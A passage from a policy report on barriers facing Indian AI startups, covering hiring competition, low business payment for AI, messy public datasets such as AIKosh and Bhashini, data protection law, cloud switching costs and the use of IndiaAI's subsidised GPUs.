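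India's own IT companies want the same people. SocialTalent reports that Infosys has changed its campus hiring to prioritise generative AI and data engineering, and that Wipro is putting more weight on demonstrated skills than on degrees. According to Flanagan, HCLTech has created a role for engineers who work alongside clients and use AI to solve their business problems. Many AI startups do similar work, so they may compete with HCLTech for both engineers and clients.

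Carnegie Endowment researchers saw a similar process worldwide in 2025, with talent concentrating in a few firms and even fewer countries. This kind of shortage is hard to separate from market concentration. But outbidding a startup for an engineer is ordinary competition and wouldn't count as exclusionary conduct.

### Training programmes

The IndiaAI Mission is the government's programme to fund compute, datasets, skills, startups and AI safety, with a budget of about 10,300 crore (103 billion) rupees. Its skills arm, IndiaAI FutureSkills, set out to support 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 PhD students, and to open data and AI labs in smaller cities. If the mission meets these targets, the PhD students would add to the supply of researchers, and most of the undergraduates and postgraduates would add to the supply of engineers.

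These figures are targets. To judge what the programme has delivered, readers would need to know how many students finished with the mission's support and how many of them would have studied AI anyway, since funding those students adds nothing to the supply of talent. It would also help to know where the graduates work three years later, because PhD students who move abroad still count towards the 500.

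In August 2026 Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a national mission to train 10 million young Indians in AI skills within a year, according to Business Standard. That is more than 27,000 people a day, so most of the courses will have to be short and online. They could teach many people to use AI tools sensibly, but they won't turn beginners into engineers who can keep a product running. The plan may therefore do more to increase customer adoption than to ease AI developers' hiring problems.

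It is hard to know how many people India should train. The chief executive of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, writes in one of its reports that the technology sector could lose 1.5 million jobs by 2031 or create up to 4 million. A training programme sized for the better outcome would be far too large for the worse one. General engineering skills are safer to teach than expertise in this year's tools because they keep their value in both cases. Nasscom's study also recommends that colleges go beyond conventional coding and teach engineering fundamentals and knowledge of particular industries.

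### Few Indian companies pay for AI

The evidence on customers is in some ways better than the evidence on talent, because the World Bank (2026) asked businesses directly about AI in a follow-up to its Enterprise Survey. Basu reports that the survey found 23.4% of Indian firms use AI, compared with 42.7% of US firms, and only 3.5% pay for AI software or subscriptions, compared with 23.1% of US firms.

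For a startup selling AI, the gap in payment is more worrying than the gap in use. If every firm that pays for AI also uses it, about 15% of India's AI-using firms pay (3.5 ÷ 23.4), compared with 54% in the United States (23.1 ÷ 42.7). If India matched the American level of use but the share of users who pay stayed the same, about 6.4% of firms would pay (42.7% × 15%), up about 3 percentage points from today's 3.5%. If use stayed the same but Indian users became as likely to pay as American ones, about 12.7% of firms would pay (23.4% × 54%), an increase of about 9 points.

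The survey may miss some spending. A company that hires an IT contractor to build a custom AI tool might not count this as buying software or a subscription, and another may get AI features within accounting software it already pays for. Some Indian startups also sell mainly to foreign customers, so their complaints about adoption might concern buyers outside India.

Other surveys make Indian businesses look far keener on AI. The World Bank's figures in the table come from Basu, and Dun & Bradstreet's come from *Indian Firms Boost AI, Only 4% Data Ready* (2026). EY's and Deloitte's come from their own publications, *The AIdea of India* and *Indian enterprises lead global peers in at-scale AI adoption across most functions* (2026) respectively. Kyndryl's come from IANS's *Nearly 25 pc Indian firms feel workforce ready for AI* (2026), Aon's from Deccan Chronicle's *AI Adoption Grows in India,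 but Workforce Readiness Still Lags* (2026), and Boston Consulting Group's from The Nation Thailand's *India tops global AI use as adoption surges across workforce* (2026).

| Survey | What it counted in India | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| World Bank | Firms that pay for AI software or subscriptions | 3.5% |
| World Bank | Firms that use AI | 23.4% |
| Deloitte | Respondents who report significant or full use | 40% |
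| Aon | Organisations that have deployed AI | 43% |
| EY | Organisations with several uses of generative AI in production | 47% |
| Kyndryl | Organisations with AI deployed broadly or in core processes | 56% |
| Boston Consulting Group | Workers who use AI regularly | 92% |
| Dun & Bradstreet | Organisations with AI projects under way | 100% |

The surveys differed in what they measured and whom they covered. A company needs only one pilot project in one department to count towards Dun & Bradstreet's 100%. EY surveyed over 200 enterprise leaders and Kyndryl surveyed senior executives, whereas the World Bank's figures describe formal businesses more widely. A consultancy's contacts are more likely to include a national bank than a textile workshop with 30 employees. The World Bank's figures are the best guide to the country as a whole, though a startup that sells only to large banks may learn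 more from EY's.

### What stops them from buying

Large companies often have trouble connecting AI to their existing systems. EY reports that 78% of Indian enterprises struggle with system integration and that 64.5% describe data governance and security as "very severe" challenges. Suppose a bank wants a startup's loan assistant. The assistant has to read customer records in a database that may be 20 years old, follow the rules on who may see what, and write its results back in the right place. Setting this up can easily take longer than building the assistant. The delay is also a problem for the startup's sales, since 91% of EY's respondents called speed of deployment the biggest factor in their buying decisions.

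Buyers with good engineers can also build software themselves. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents to a global McKinsey survey said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it in-house. AI coding tools have made this cheaper. If Indian companies behave similarly, startups may have trouble selling to companies with many engineers, which can write their own software, as well as to those with few, which find the product hard to install.

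Price matters too, although it looks like a minor problem in The Dialogue's survey. The 67% of businesses that found the cost reasonable don't include any that looked at the price and declined. The World Bank's results suggest that many companies did decline, or at least that many are content with free tools.

Small companies also have problems that have little to do with AI. A workshop that still keeps its stock records on paper, for example, is unlikely to start using an AI agent. An International Monetary Fund analysis reported by ETV Bharat found that few Indian firms do research and development, that they make limited use of foreign technology, and that smaller firms face more barriers to growing and improving.

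### Kyndryl and Aon on workforce readiness

In a survey published in July 2026, Kyndryl asked 1,100 senior business and technology leaders in eight countries, including India, whether their staff were ready for AI. According to IANS, around 25% of Indian companies said their workforce was adequately prepared, down 12 percentage points from 2025, while 56% had deployed AI broadly or embedded it in core processes. Among Indian leaders, 81% worried that AI would advance faster than their workforce, rules and ways of working could adapt.

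The size of the drop in readiness, from 37% to 25%, is uncertain. If Kyndryl spread its respondents evenly over the eight countries, about 138 of them were in India. If it had as many Indian respondents in 2025 and chose them at random both times, the margin of error on the change would be about 11 points, so the true fall could be anything from about 1 to 23 points. Companies may also have become more realistic. A manager who has never deployed AI can easily believe that the staff are ready, and may change her mind after using it for six months.

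IANS compares the 56% with 36% for 2025, but the earlier figure is the share of respondents who said AI was "fully integrated" across their organisations. This is a stricter condition than broad deployment, so at least part of the 20-point rise may come from the change in wording.

Aon found that 43% of Indian organisations had deployed AI and another 20% were piloting it. Deccan Chronicle reports that organisations still have trouble turning their investments in AI and workforce data into results for their staff, but that "strong talent availability" supports faster adoption. This seems to conflict with The Dialogue's finding that skilled staff is one of the two most-cited barriers. One possible reason is that employers in Aon's survey were thinking of the general workforce, or had enough money to hire whom they wanted, while the startups in The Dialogue's survey were looking for a few specialists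 on a tight budget.

Both companies sell services related to their findings. Kyndryl runs and modernises other companies' IT systems, and Aon advises employers on pay, benefits and workforce planning. A company that learns its workforce is unprepared may well hire one of them, so both have a reason to ask questions that bring out problems and to publicise the worst answers. That doesn't make the numbers false, and Aon's remark about strong talent availability does little to promote its services. The World Bank, which has less to gain from its results, also warned that skills, infrastructure and other barriers could limit adoption.

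### Is weak demand partly a skills problem?

A company may decide not to buy AI because its staff lack the skills to use it. If nobody there can compare vendors, connect the product to the company's records or notice when its answers are wrong, the manager has good reason not to buy it. The startup records a lost customer, but the cause is the customer's lack of skills. In the World Bank's survey, Indian firms said education and infrastructure had room for improvement, which is consistent with this explanation.

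Kyndryl's results, however, suggest that unprepared staff don't prevent adoption, at least at large companies. 56% have deployed AI broadly but only 25% say their workforce is ready, so at least 31% deployed it without a workforce they consider ready. For these companies, the lack of skills is more likely to cause problems after the purchase, when employees ignore the tool or use it badly and the company doesn't renew its subscription. A startup that depends on annual contracts would see this as a failure of customer adoption, just as it would a lost first sale.

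Customers control some of this. Only 33% of Kyndryl's Indian respondents had formal budgets and proactive strategies for training staff, though 69% had redesigned roles to support AI. If Boston Consulting Group is right that 92% of Indian workers use AI regularly, most already have basic familiarity with it. They more likely lack the ability to rebuild a process around AI and check the results, which few people learn from using a chatbot on their phone.

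Weak demand can also cause a shortage of talent. Suppose a startup has ten customers who each pay 5 lakh rupees a year. Its revenue of 50 lakh covers one engineer at 30 lakh and leaves little for computing, rent and other staff. If a capability centre offers the engineer 45 lakh, the startup loses her. With 40 customers, it would earn 200 lakh a year and could match the offer. In a survey, the founder might tick talent, customer adoption or both, but more customers would ease both problems.

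A trial could show how much of the weak demand for AI comes from a lack of skills. A state government could choose 400 small companies that don't pay for AI, offer practical training to the staff of 200 picked at random, and count how many companies in each group had bought an AI product a year later. If the trained companies bought far more, courses for ordinary employees would be a good way to help AI startups. If they bought no more than the others, startups would do better to look at their prices and products.

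## Why data that exists is still hard to use

In The Dialogue's survey, 63.2% of AI developers named data standardisation as their biggest data problem, and Rediff describes it as a greater hurdle than a shortage of data. If so, much of the data that Indian developers want already exists but is hard to use.

### Two files about the same districts

Suppose a small startup wants to predict rice harvests and sell the forecasts to crop insurers. It needs to combine two public datasets, one on each district's rice production and one on its rainfall. The files in this example are invented, but the changes to the districts are real.

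The production figures come as PDFs. A PDF records where each number sits on the page, so a program has to work out its row and column. Spreadsheets can be almost as hard to process. If a merged cell contains "Uttar Pradesh" beside dozens of districts, many programs will attach the state's name to the top district and leave the rest blank. The National Statistics Office keeps its older data in PDFs, images and Excel files with merged cells and Hindi text, according to PIB's *AI-Driven Transformation of India's Statistical and Data Ecosystem* (2026), a government briefing.

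Once the numbers are in a table, the startup has to find out what each column means. "Production" could be paddy, which still has its husk, or milled rice, which weighs about a third less. If one district reports 300,000 tonnes of paddy and its neighbour reports 200,000 tonnes of milled rice, they grew about the same amount. A model trained on that column would learn that the first district grew 50% more.

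To join the files, the startup has to match each district across them, but names are unreliable. Allahabad became Prayagraj in 2018. Uttar Pradesh and Himachal Pradesh each have a district called Hamirpur. A Hindi file may have the names in Devanagari script, or in an old font whose text turns into meaningless Latin letters when someone copies it. Shared codes would solve this, but one department might use census codes while the other uses codes from the Local Government Directory, the central government's list of administrative areas.

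District boundaries also change. In 2016, Telangana split Adilabad into four districts. A developer can reconstruct the old district's rice production by adding up production in the four new ones, but has to average their rainfall, weighted by area, because adding it would give roughly four times the actual figure. Nobody can work out what each of the four parts grew before 2016 unless the department kept figures for smaller areas.

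The units and dates also don't match. Some of the production figures are in tonnes and others in quintals of 100 kilograms. They cover crop years, from July to June, while the rainfall file covers calendar years. If the rainfall figures are monthly, the developer can add up the right twelve months, but annual totals can't be converted to crop years.

Finally, the startup needs metadata and a licence. Metadata describes a dataset, including who collected it, how, and whether the figures are final. The licence sets out what others may do with the data. Without a licence, an insurer's lawyers may refuse to let the insurer buy a product built on the data.

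The times in this table are illustrative guesses, based on an engineer who earns 30 lakh rupees a year, or about 12,000 rupees per working day.

| Step | What the developer does | Days | Cost in rupees |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| File format | Extracts the tables and checks them against the originals | 4 | 48,000 |
| Column definitions | Finds out whether "production" means paddy or milled rice | 1 | 12,000 |
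| Names, codes and scripts | Links every version of each district's name to one code | 2 | 24,000 |
| Boundary changes | Combines new districts to match old ones | 2 | 24,000 |
| Units and dates | Converts quintals to tonnes and calendar months to crop years | 1 | 12,000 |
| Metadata and licence | Asks both departments for whatever the files leave out | 2 | 24,000 |
| Total | | 12 | 144,000 |

Joining two departments' files costs a startup with annual revenue of 50 lakh rupees almost 3% of that revenue. The startup has to redo some of the work whenever a department changes its file's layout. If 50 startups want the same data, they spend a total of 600 days on a job that the two departments could do once, in 12 days.

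AI tools can now do much of this work. The statistics ministry offers one that extracts old data from documents and stores it in a database, according to PIB. If such tools cut the time for extracting, matching, combining and converting from nine days to two, the total would fall to five days, or 60,000 rupees. Three of those five days would go on definitions, metadata and the licence. A model can guess whether a column refers to paddy, but if the answer isn't in the file, somebody still has to ask the department.

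### Four different complaints

A developer who complains about data may mean any of four things, and each has its own remedy:

- **The data doesn't exist.** Stories of the Lepcha community are disappearing because people pass them on only by word of mouth, according to Webindia123's *Data is the oil for AI models* (2026). Somebody has to record them.
- **The data is closed.** Only partner organisations can use some of the data that cities and transport agencies hold, according to a brief by the Centre for Society and Policy (2026), part of the Indian Institute of Science. The owner has to open it.
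- **The data is open but messy.** The rice and rainfall files are like this. Somebody has to standardise them.
- **The law forbids the use.** A hospital may have thousands of neatly labelled scans and no right to give them to a startup. The startup needs the patients' consent, properly anonymised data or an exemption.

The 63.2% who named standardisation were mostly complaining about messy data. Only 15% of developers find government-held datasets readily accessible, but the other 85% could have had any of the four problems in mind, including that no ministry ever collected the data.

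If 106 developers answered both questions, at least 51 of the 67 who chose standardisation did not find government datasets readily accessible, because only 16 developers did. Some of them may have had the same poorly standardised data in mind for both answers. Others may need a ministry to release data before anyone can standardise it.

According to press accounts, the standardisation question wasn't limited to government data. A startup that sells to banks, for example, may spend more time on its customers' records than on government data, and better public datasets wouldn't reduce that work.

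The survey probably also undercounts missing data, because founders tend to choose products for which they can get data. A founder who wanted to build a Lepcha voice assistant but found no recordings may well have built a Hindi one instead, and would now report messy Hindi transcripts rather than missing Lepcha recordings.

### Portals and a draft policy

India's open-data portal, data.gov.in, dates from 2012 and has thousands of datasets from central and state bodies. The Centre for Society and Policy says many of them are PDFs or unstructured CSV files (tables stored as plain text), often without consistent documentation. Amazon Web Services supported the centre's research and might prefer a debate about data to one about cloud providers, but anyone can check the centre's claim by downloading a few files.

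NITI Aayog launched a second portal, the National Data and Analytics Platform, in 2022. By November 2025 it had 6,088 datasets from 53 ministries in a common schema, meaning an agreed set of columns and definitions. If it held both the rice and the rainfall data, the startup would save most of its 12 days. But the platform averages only about 115 datasets per ministry, and the centre writes that many important ministries and departments have yet to contribute their priority datasets in AI-ready form.

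The National Statistics Office has done the most to improve access. In February 2026 it released a trial version of a server that lets AI tools query official statistics directly, without downloading large files. The server covers 21 statistical products on the office's e-Sankhyiki portal, which has more than 136 million records, according to PIB. This solves the PDF problem for those products, but two of them could still define a district differently.

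Somebody with authority over all the ministries would have to settle such differences. The draft National Data Governance Framework Policy of 2022 proposed an India Data Management Office to write common rules for sharing data and run a programme of anonymised datasets. In July 2026, the Centre for Society and Policy still described the policy as a draft and wrote that the office had yet to become a body with clear authority, staff and a budget. Meanwhile, ministries are unsure what to share and how to anonymise it, and an unsure official may decide it is safer to release nothing.

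In March 2024 the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted an international standard on the stages data goes through in an AI system, and it has since adopted most of a series on data quality. These standards cover how to measure, document and manage quality. They don't set a national list of district codes, so two departments could both comply and still produce files that don't match. The centre also finds that adoption is patchy and that many datasets lack basic metadata, quality indicators or licence terms.

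### AIKosh

The government intends AIKosh, its national repository of datasets and models, to list each dataset's source, format, language and licence and to show how ready the data is for AI. The platform has grown quickly. The November figure in the table comes from the Centre for Society and Policy, and the others come from Sachdeva's *Accessing AI Data*.

| Date | Datasets | Downloads |
|---|---:|---:|
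| 6 March 2025 (launch) | Over 300 | Not given |
| 14 November 2025 | Over 3,528 | Not given |
| 30 December 2025 | 5,500 | 26,000 |
| 2 August 2026 | 13,970 | 55,706 |

By August 2026 AIKosh also had 329 models and 26,951 registered users, so the average user had downloaded about two items. Even if every download was of a dataset, the average dataset had been downloaded about four times, down from nearly five in December. The fall may be because newer datasets have had less time to attract users. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since a student who opens a file once counts as much as a company that trains a model on it.

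Sachdeva reports that Sarvam AI and BharatGen, a government-funded consortium, have both used the platform's data for language models. She also notes that the ministry set no targets and that there are no figures on whether the datasets have helped people build things. She worries about checking the data, too. The platform added about 39 datasets a day between December and August, and someone would have to look at each one to know whether its columns are labeled accurately.

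A place in the catalogue doesn't guarantee access. Anyone can download an open dataset, but a restricted one requires the contributor's approval, and a private one is available only to people the contributor admits. The counts don't show how many datasets are open, restricted or private. Only institutions can contribute, so a freelancer who spent a month cleaning the rice files can't upload the result.

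The IndiaAI Mission's datasets platform has a budget of 199.55 crore rupees over five years, just under 2% of the mission's total. Compute gets 4,563.36 crore, about 23 times as much. A large gap makes sense because chips cost much more than catalogues. But the developers surveyed were mostly content with their choice of compute providers and unhappy about data, and some of the missing work on data wouldn't cost much.

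The Centre for Society and Policy recommends paying for data stewards, people in each major department who are responsible for its datasets. If a steward cost 15 lakh rupees a year, one in each of 53 ministries would cost about 8 crore, a fifth of the platform's average annual budget. Hiring stewards would address a common cause of bad data. In an interview for *Why AI governance starts with data management* (Liaw, 2026), Renata Ávila, who heads the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open data, blames bad data mostly on "under-resourced and overworked civil servants". Stewards would have to be trained people, whom the centre considers scarce, so India's data problem is partly a talent shortage too.

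The government seems to accept much of the diagnosis. On 20 August 2026, the day after The Dialogue published its report, the IndiaAI Mission held a workshop in New Delhi on opening up India's data for AI. The IT ministry called it a vital step towards more engagement between those who hold data and those who build with it, according to News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission organises workshop on AIKosh to strengthen India's AI-ready data ecosystem* (2026). The article mentions no new rules or deadlines.

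### Indian languages

Language data is the hardest case because developers can face all four problems in one project. Amitabh Nag, the chief executive of Bhashini, told a summit in December 2026 that the platform started without data for its low-resource languages, those with little digital material. Webindia123 reports that people went into the field with pictures, described them aloud and translated the descriptions. With pictures, speakers don't have to read a prompt in a language that may have little writing.

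Bhashini then asked the public to donate their voices through a campaign called Bhasha Daan, which had gathered fewer than 80,000 usable samples by the time of the Centre for Society and Policy's brief. If a sample lasts about five seconds, that is roughly 110 hours of speech, or five hours for each of India's 22 scheduled languages (those listed in the constitution). OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper, its speech-recognition model, on 680,000 hours. A developer can adapt an existing model with far less speech, but five hours won't cover a language's accents and dialects.

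State governments now run many of the collection campaigns with Bhashini, some paid and some unpaid. New data can bring new inconsistencies. Goa's campaign, for example, collects Konkani, which Goans write in both Devanagari and Latin letters. If one collection uses Devanagari and another uses Latin, a developer has to convert one of them and will get some spellings wrong.

Transcribers may write the same word differently. One may write the English word "mobile" in Latin letters and another in Devanagari, so a speech model that recognises the word correctly can still be marked wrong because its spelling differs from the transcript's. Computers can also store the Hindi letter क़ as either one character or two. The versions look identical on screen, but a simple search for one will miss the other. A collector can prevent most of these problems with a page of instructions before recording starts,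 while fixing them afterwards means going through every transcript.

Some language data exists, but universities and voluntary groups hold it. According to *CivicSabha 2.0*, the non-profit CivicDataLab leads a team that helps such organisations put good language datasets on platforms like AIKosh, in collaboration with Bhashini and with funding from the Gates Foundation. Recordings also raise legal questions, because a voice can identify a person and someone who gave a sample for a free public service may not have agreed to its use in a commercial product.

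Bhashini has nonetheless become a large service. It supports more than 350 models and handles over 24 million inferences a day, with more than nine billion so far. These figures provide little evidence about the smaller languages, because most of the inferences could be in Hindi and a few other large ones. Usage and error rates for each language would show how much the field recordings have helped.

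### Personal data

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers digital data about anyone who can be identified from it. An organisation generally needs the person's consent or another listed ground, such as a medical emergency. The Centre for Society and Policy explains that consent has to be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous", and that the organisation may use the data only for the purpose it specified. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025. They originally gave organisations 18 months, until May 2027, to meet most of their duties.

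The limit on purpose matters most for AI training. Suppose a bank has recorded a million customer calls in Tamil, with customers' permission to record them "to handle your query". If a startup wanted to train a speech model on the calls, the bank would have to ask its customers again, because training is a different purpose. If a tenth agreed, the startup would have 100,000 calls, perhaps with too few from older or more cautious people.

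A customer may also withdraw consent, and the bank then generally has to erase the data and make its contractors do the same. Removing a recording's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting the recording, and the Act has no specific provision on whether a developer must try.

Two exemptions could help developers. The Act doesn't apply to personal data that people have themselves made public, such as in a public blog post, or that another law requires someone to publish. But a developer who collects text from the web can't easily tell whether the person it describes posted it, and copyright may still protect the text. The Act also exempts processing necessary for research or statistics, if it follows prescribed standards and nobody uses the data to make decisions about the particular people in it. A university's speech project might well qualify, but it is much less clear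 whether a company that trains a commercial product is doing "research".

Anonymised data avoids the problem if nobody can be identified from it. AIKosh is meant for non-personal and anonymised datasets, according to IMPRI's *IndiaAI Datasets Platform (AIKosh) 2025*. But deleting names is often not enough. If a village has only one woman over 90, a health record with her village, sex and age identifies her. A careful publisher would replace her age with a range or her village with the district, which makes the data safer but less useful. The Centre for Society and Policy finds that the ability to do this varies widely between ministries, states and companies. Weak safeguards can therefore expose people, while worried officials elsewhere withhold data that would have been safe to share.

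Another approach is to bring the model to the data. PIB reports that in February 2026 the government launched BODH, a platform where developers can train and test health AI on anonymised real-world datasets, with privacy safeguards. For financial data, India has an account aggregator system that lets people share their bank records with a service they choose. This works well for a loan app that needs one customer's statements, but it is a slow way to build a training set because every person has to agree.

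Standardisation removes none of these limits and can make one worse. Common identifiers make two datasets easy to join, but they also make it easier to work out who is in them. District codes are harmless, but a shared patient number would let anyone with both a hospital file and a pharmacy file match a person's records across the two.

### Would large firms gain just as much?

Google and a startup in Coimbatore can both use an open dataset, but large firms have more engineers to exploit it, more products to use it in, and private data that nobody else has to combine it with. Storyboard18 reports that the CCI's market study found these firms already have a decisive edge in access to data. The Government of India also wants the value created from the country's data to stay in India, and letting anyone download the data for free does nothing to ensure that.

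Large firms would benefit too, and in rupees they might benefit more. But the cost of cleaning data is mostly fixed. The 144,000 rupees for cleaning the rice and rainfall files is almost 3% of the small startup's revenue but a negligible share of a large company's, and the large company has probably paid it already. Publishing the files in a common format would save each company 12 days, but only the startup might otherwise have abandoned the product.

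How standardising public data affects competition depends on whether that data is enough to build the product. Suppose a large firm's harvest forecasts are right 85% of the time because it cleaned the files years ago, and a startup has no forecasts to sell. With standardised data, the large firm might reach 87% and the startup 80%, and insurers could choose between two suppliers. Now suppose good forecasts also require the purchase records of a million farmers, which only the large firm has. Both firms would still gain from the public files, but the startup might reach only 60%, and insurers would still have only one viable supplier.

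Standardised public data is therefore most likely to help small firms whose products depend mainly on public information, such as crop forecasts, court translation or guides to government schemes. It will help small firms less in advertising or shopping, where companies learn from their own users. Deccan Chronicle reports that the CCI's advice on AI similarly lists better access to data as one way to lower entry barriers.

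The government could try to favour startups by putting valuable datasets at AIKosh's restricted level and approving startups first. Every startup would then have to apply and wait, and a large firm could still get the data by buying an approved startup. An open licence with good documentation is simpler and lets the startup spend its 12 days on the forecasts.

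## Dependence on public cloud and the price of computing

In The Dialogue's survey, 85% of AI developers use a public cloud and 74.5% see enough choice among compute providers, but The Dialogue flagged affordability as a concern, according to Free Press Journal.

### What a developer rents

A startup with a translation helpline might rent GPUs from a cloud provider to run its model, along with ordinary processors for its website, storage for recordings, and a database that the provider maintains. The provider bills for each separately. It charges for GPUs by the hour, storage by the gigabyte per month, and data that leaves the cloud by the gigabyte. If the startup uses another company's model instead of running its own, it usually pays by the token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes.

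On-demand rental has the highest hourly price, but the customer can stop at any time. A customer who commits for one or three years gets a lower rate and has to pay even when the chips sit idle.

Buying a GPU makes sense only for a company that keeps it busy. Suppose a GPU and its share of a server cost 30 lakh rupees, and power, cooling and repairs add 10 lakh over five years. Five years is 43,800 hours, so a chip that runs constantly costs about 91 rupees an hour. A startup that uses it a quarter of the time pays 365 rupees per hour of use. If a cloud charges 250 rupees an hour, buying is cheaper only if the startup uses the chip more than about 37% of the time.

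Few new startups can count on that, which explains much of the 85%. Convenience matters too. Carnegie Endowment researchers found in 2024 that Indian startups preferred hyperscalers because they bundle computing with storage, security and customer support. According to Infinity Compliance's *Smaller AI startups echo Indian watchdog's anti-trust concerns*, Srikanth V, a co-founder of the AI company Fractal Analytics, said hyperscalers' layers of software make it easier for startups to grow. He said the Indian providers Yotta, Neysa and E2E don't match them.

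The 85% doesn't measure dependence on hyperscalers, though, since Yotta and E2E also sell public cloud services. It doesn't measure dependence on rented GPUs either, because it would include a startup that keeps its website on a cloud and its model on its own machine.

### Choice, price and the freedom to leave

Suppose ten providers each charge 250 rupees an hour for a GPU. A startup that can afford only 100 can't rent from any of them. Another startup can easily pay 250, but it has built its product around one provider's database and would need months to rebuild the product for another provider, so it can choose freely among the ten only when it starts its next product.

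The survey's 74.5% figure is about the number of providers. The press accounts don't show how many developers can afford compute or could switch providers, because businesses answered the questions about cost and consumers answered those about switching.

The number of providers can overstate how easily companies can get computing power if no provider has spare chips. In October 2026, founders and investors told Business Standard that GPUs take three to four months to arrive (*Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip*, 2026). Sheetal Lalwani, chief operating officer of the payments company Juspay, said the company wanted to spend more on GPUs but would have to wait three to six months for them.

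Some of these companies were buying chips, so their complaints don't directly contradict the 74.5%. But Rahul Agarwalla of SenseAI Ventures, an investment firm, described a similar shortage of computing capacity in general. He said customers who commit for three years have a better chance of getting capacity, but startups find it hard to forecast their needs. A startup that commits to ten GPUs and needs only five pays twice as much for each GPU-hour it uses, and it can't easily leave before the three years are up.

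Agarwalla also said affordability isn't an issue in a startup's first year, because cloud companies give startups free credits. A survey of young startups could therefore understate how hard it is to afford computing. A founder eight months in may report no trouble with compute, then face a bill of several lakh rupees a month by the following summer.

The price of computing can also change after a startup has signed contracts with its customers. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions, says startups often promise customers a fixed price for a long period. Suppose a startup sells a helpline for 1 lakh rupees a month and spends 40,000 on computing and 50,000 on everything else, leaving a profit of 10,000. If computing becomes 50% more expensive, the startup loses 10,000 a month until the contract ends.

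### What it costs to switch

The CCI's market study lists switching costs among the risks to competition in AI, according to ProMarket. In a hypothetical case, a startup pays its cloud provider 6 lakh rupees a month, a rival would charge 4 lakh for the same work, and engineers cost 12,000 rupees a day.

| Cost of moving | Lakh rupees |
|---|---:|
| Transferring 25,000 gigabytes of data at 8 rupees each | 2.0 |
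| Rewriting code that uses the old provider's own services (50 days) | 6.0 |
| Training engineers on the new provider's tools (10 days) | 1.2 |
| Paying for the new cloud for three weeks while the old one still runs | 2.8 |
| Total | 12.0 |

The break-even point is the migration cost divided by the monthly saving. If migration costs 12 lakh and saves 2 lakh a month, it pays for itself after six months. A startup with five months of cash left would run out of money before then.

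Half of the cost of switching cloud providers comes from proprietary services. A startup that uses PostgreSQL, an open-source database that most clouds offer, can move with few changes to its code, but one that uses a database only Amazon sells has to rewrite every part of its product that reads from it. The proprietary option is often quicker to set up, so a founder in a hurry may choose it and not learn how much switching costs until two years later.

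Transfer fees matter less here, though they get more attention. In 2024 Google, Amazon and Microsoft said they would waive these fees for customers who leave altogether, which would cut this startup's break-even time to five months. Companies that regularly move data between two clouds generally still have to pay them.

Startup credits change the calculation more. Suppose the present provider's credits cover 3 lakh of the monthly bill for another five months. The startup pays only the remaining 3 lakh, so moving now would raise its monthly bill by 1 lakh. By the time the credits would have run out, it would be 17 lakh behind and would need another eight and a half months to recover, so it does better to wait. Credits can therefore keep a startup with its provider while its product is still small and easy to move. The Carnegie Endowment researchers heard that the terms of such credits aren't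 always transparent and that startups find it difficult to move their data as their needs change.

Switching costs also let a provider charge more. A startup that plans 12 months ahead won't spend 12 lakh on a move unless the move saves more than 1 lakh a month, so its provider can charge up to 1 lakh a month more than a rival and keep the customer. Providers may still compete hard for new customers, as their generous credits suggest. A developer can honestly report having enough choice while paying this premium.

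Some evidence suggests that lock-in is not widespread. Whalesbook's *Indian AI Firms Boost Multi-Cloud Use, Avoiding Big Tech Lock-in* reports on a survey by the Esya Centre, a think tank, which found that Indian AI companies use several clouds. This gives them some bargaining power, since they can put new work on whichever cloud is cheaper. But a company that keeps its records on one cloud and its model on another may be unable to replace either supplier.

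### The government's subsidised chips

Through the IndiaAI Mission, the government tries to make compute cheaper by paying part of approved users' GPU rental bills. Private companies bid to supply the GPUs and rent them out through a government portal. By March 2026 the pool had 38,231 GPUs, according to IANS (2026), against an original target of 10,000.

The government usually quotes a price of about 65 rupees per GPU-hour, averaged over many kinds of chip. The H100, an Nvidia chip widely used to train large models, cost 92 rupees an hour in July 2025, according to Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. The table's H100 price before subsidy comes from Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), and its prices for the A100, an older and slower Nvidia chip, come from the Centre for Society and Policy.

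| Chip and supplier | Rupees per GPU-hour |
|---|---:|
| Average GPU, IndiaAI pool, after subsidy | About 65 |
| H100, IndiaAI pool, after subsidy | 92 |
| H100, IndiaAI pool, lowest bid before subsidy | About 140 |
| A100, government supercomputer AIRAWAT, no subsidy | About 160 |
| A100, E2E Networks, through the IndiaAI portal | About 180 |
| A100, international clouds, on demand | About 320–360 |

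An approved user can rent an H100 for less than a third of what international clouds charge for the slower A100. This comparison slightly overstates the government's price advantage, because large customers of international clouds negotiate discounts and those clouds' prices include access to better tools.

Even at 92 rupees per GPU-hour, running eight H100s all month costs about 5.4 lakh rupees, more than the 4.2 lakh or so that a startup with annual revenue of 50 lakh takes in each month.

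Government bodies have received about as many approvals as startups. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 were with government entities, 76 with startups and small firms, and 27 with academia and researchers, according to IANS. By August the total was 237 projects with 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The whole GPU pool could supply that many hours in just over ten days.

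That total evidently leaves out the largest users. Sarvam AI alone had support for 4,096 H100s over six months, according to veda.ng, a personal site that compiles official and press figures. This comes to about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for the 237 projects. In return for the subsidy, the government may take a stake of 1–2% in the company.

A better measure of use comes from a letter from IndiaAI to its providers, which The Economic Times reported and veda.ng summarises. Providers had committed 33,099 GPUs. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, who were using 7,418, or 22% of the total. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (March 2026) also puts use at about a fifth. If all of Sarvam's chips were running when IndiaAI took its count, Sarvam alone accounted for more than half of the use.

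The Centre for Society and Policy used the portal to count 22,754 GPUs allocated by November 2025, far more than the 12,638 in the letter. The figures may differ because some allocations had ended, or because the portal's figure includes chips that users had not yet received. Use still seems to have been low in October 2026, when a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

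### Why the chips sit idle

About 80% of the unused GPUs reported in IndiaAI's letter had no assigned user, so the main problem arises before anyone starts using them. According to telecomlive, the causes are slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

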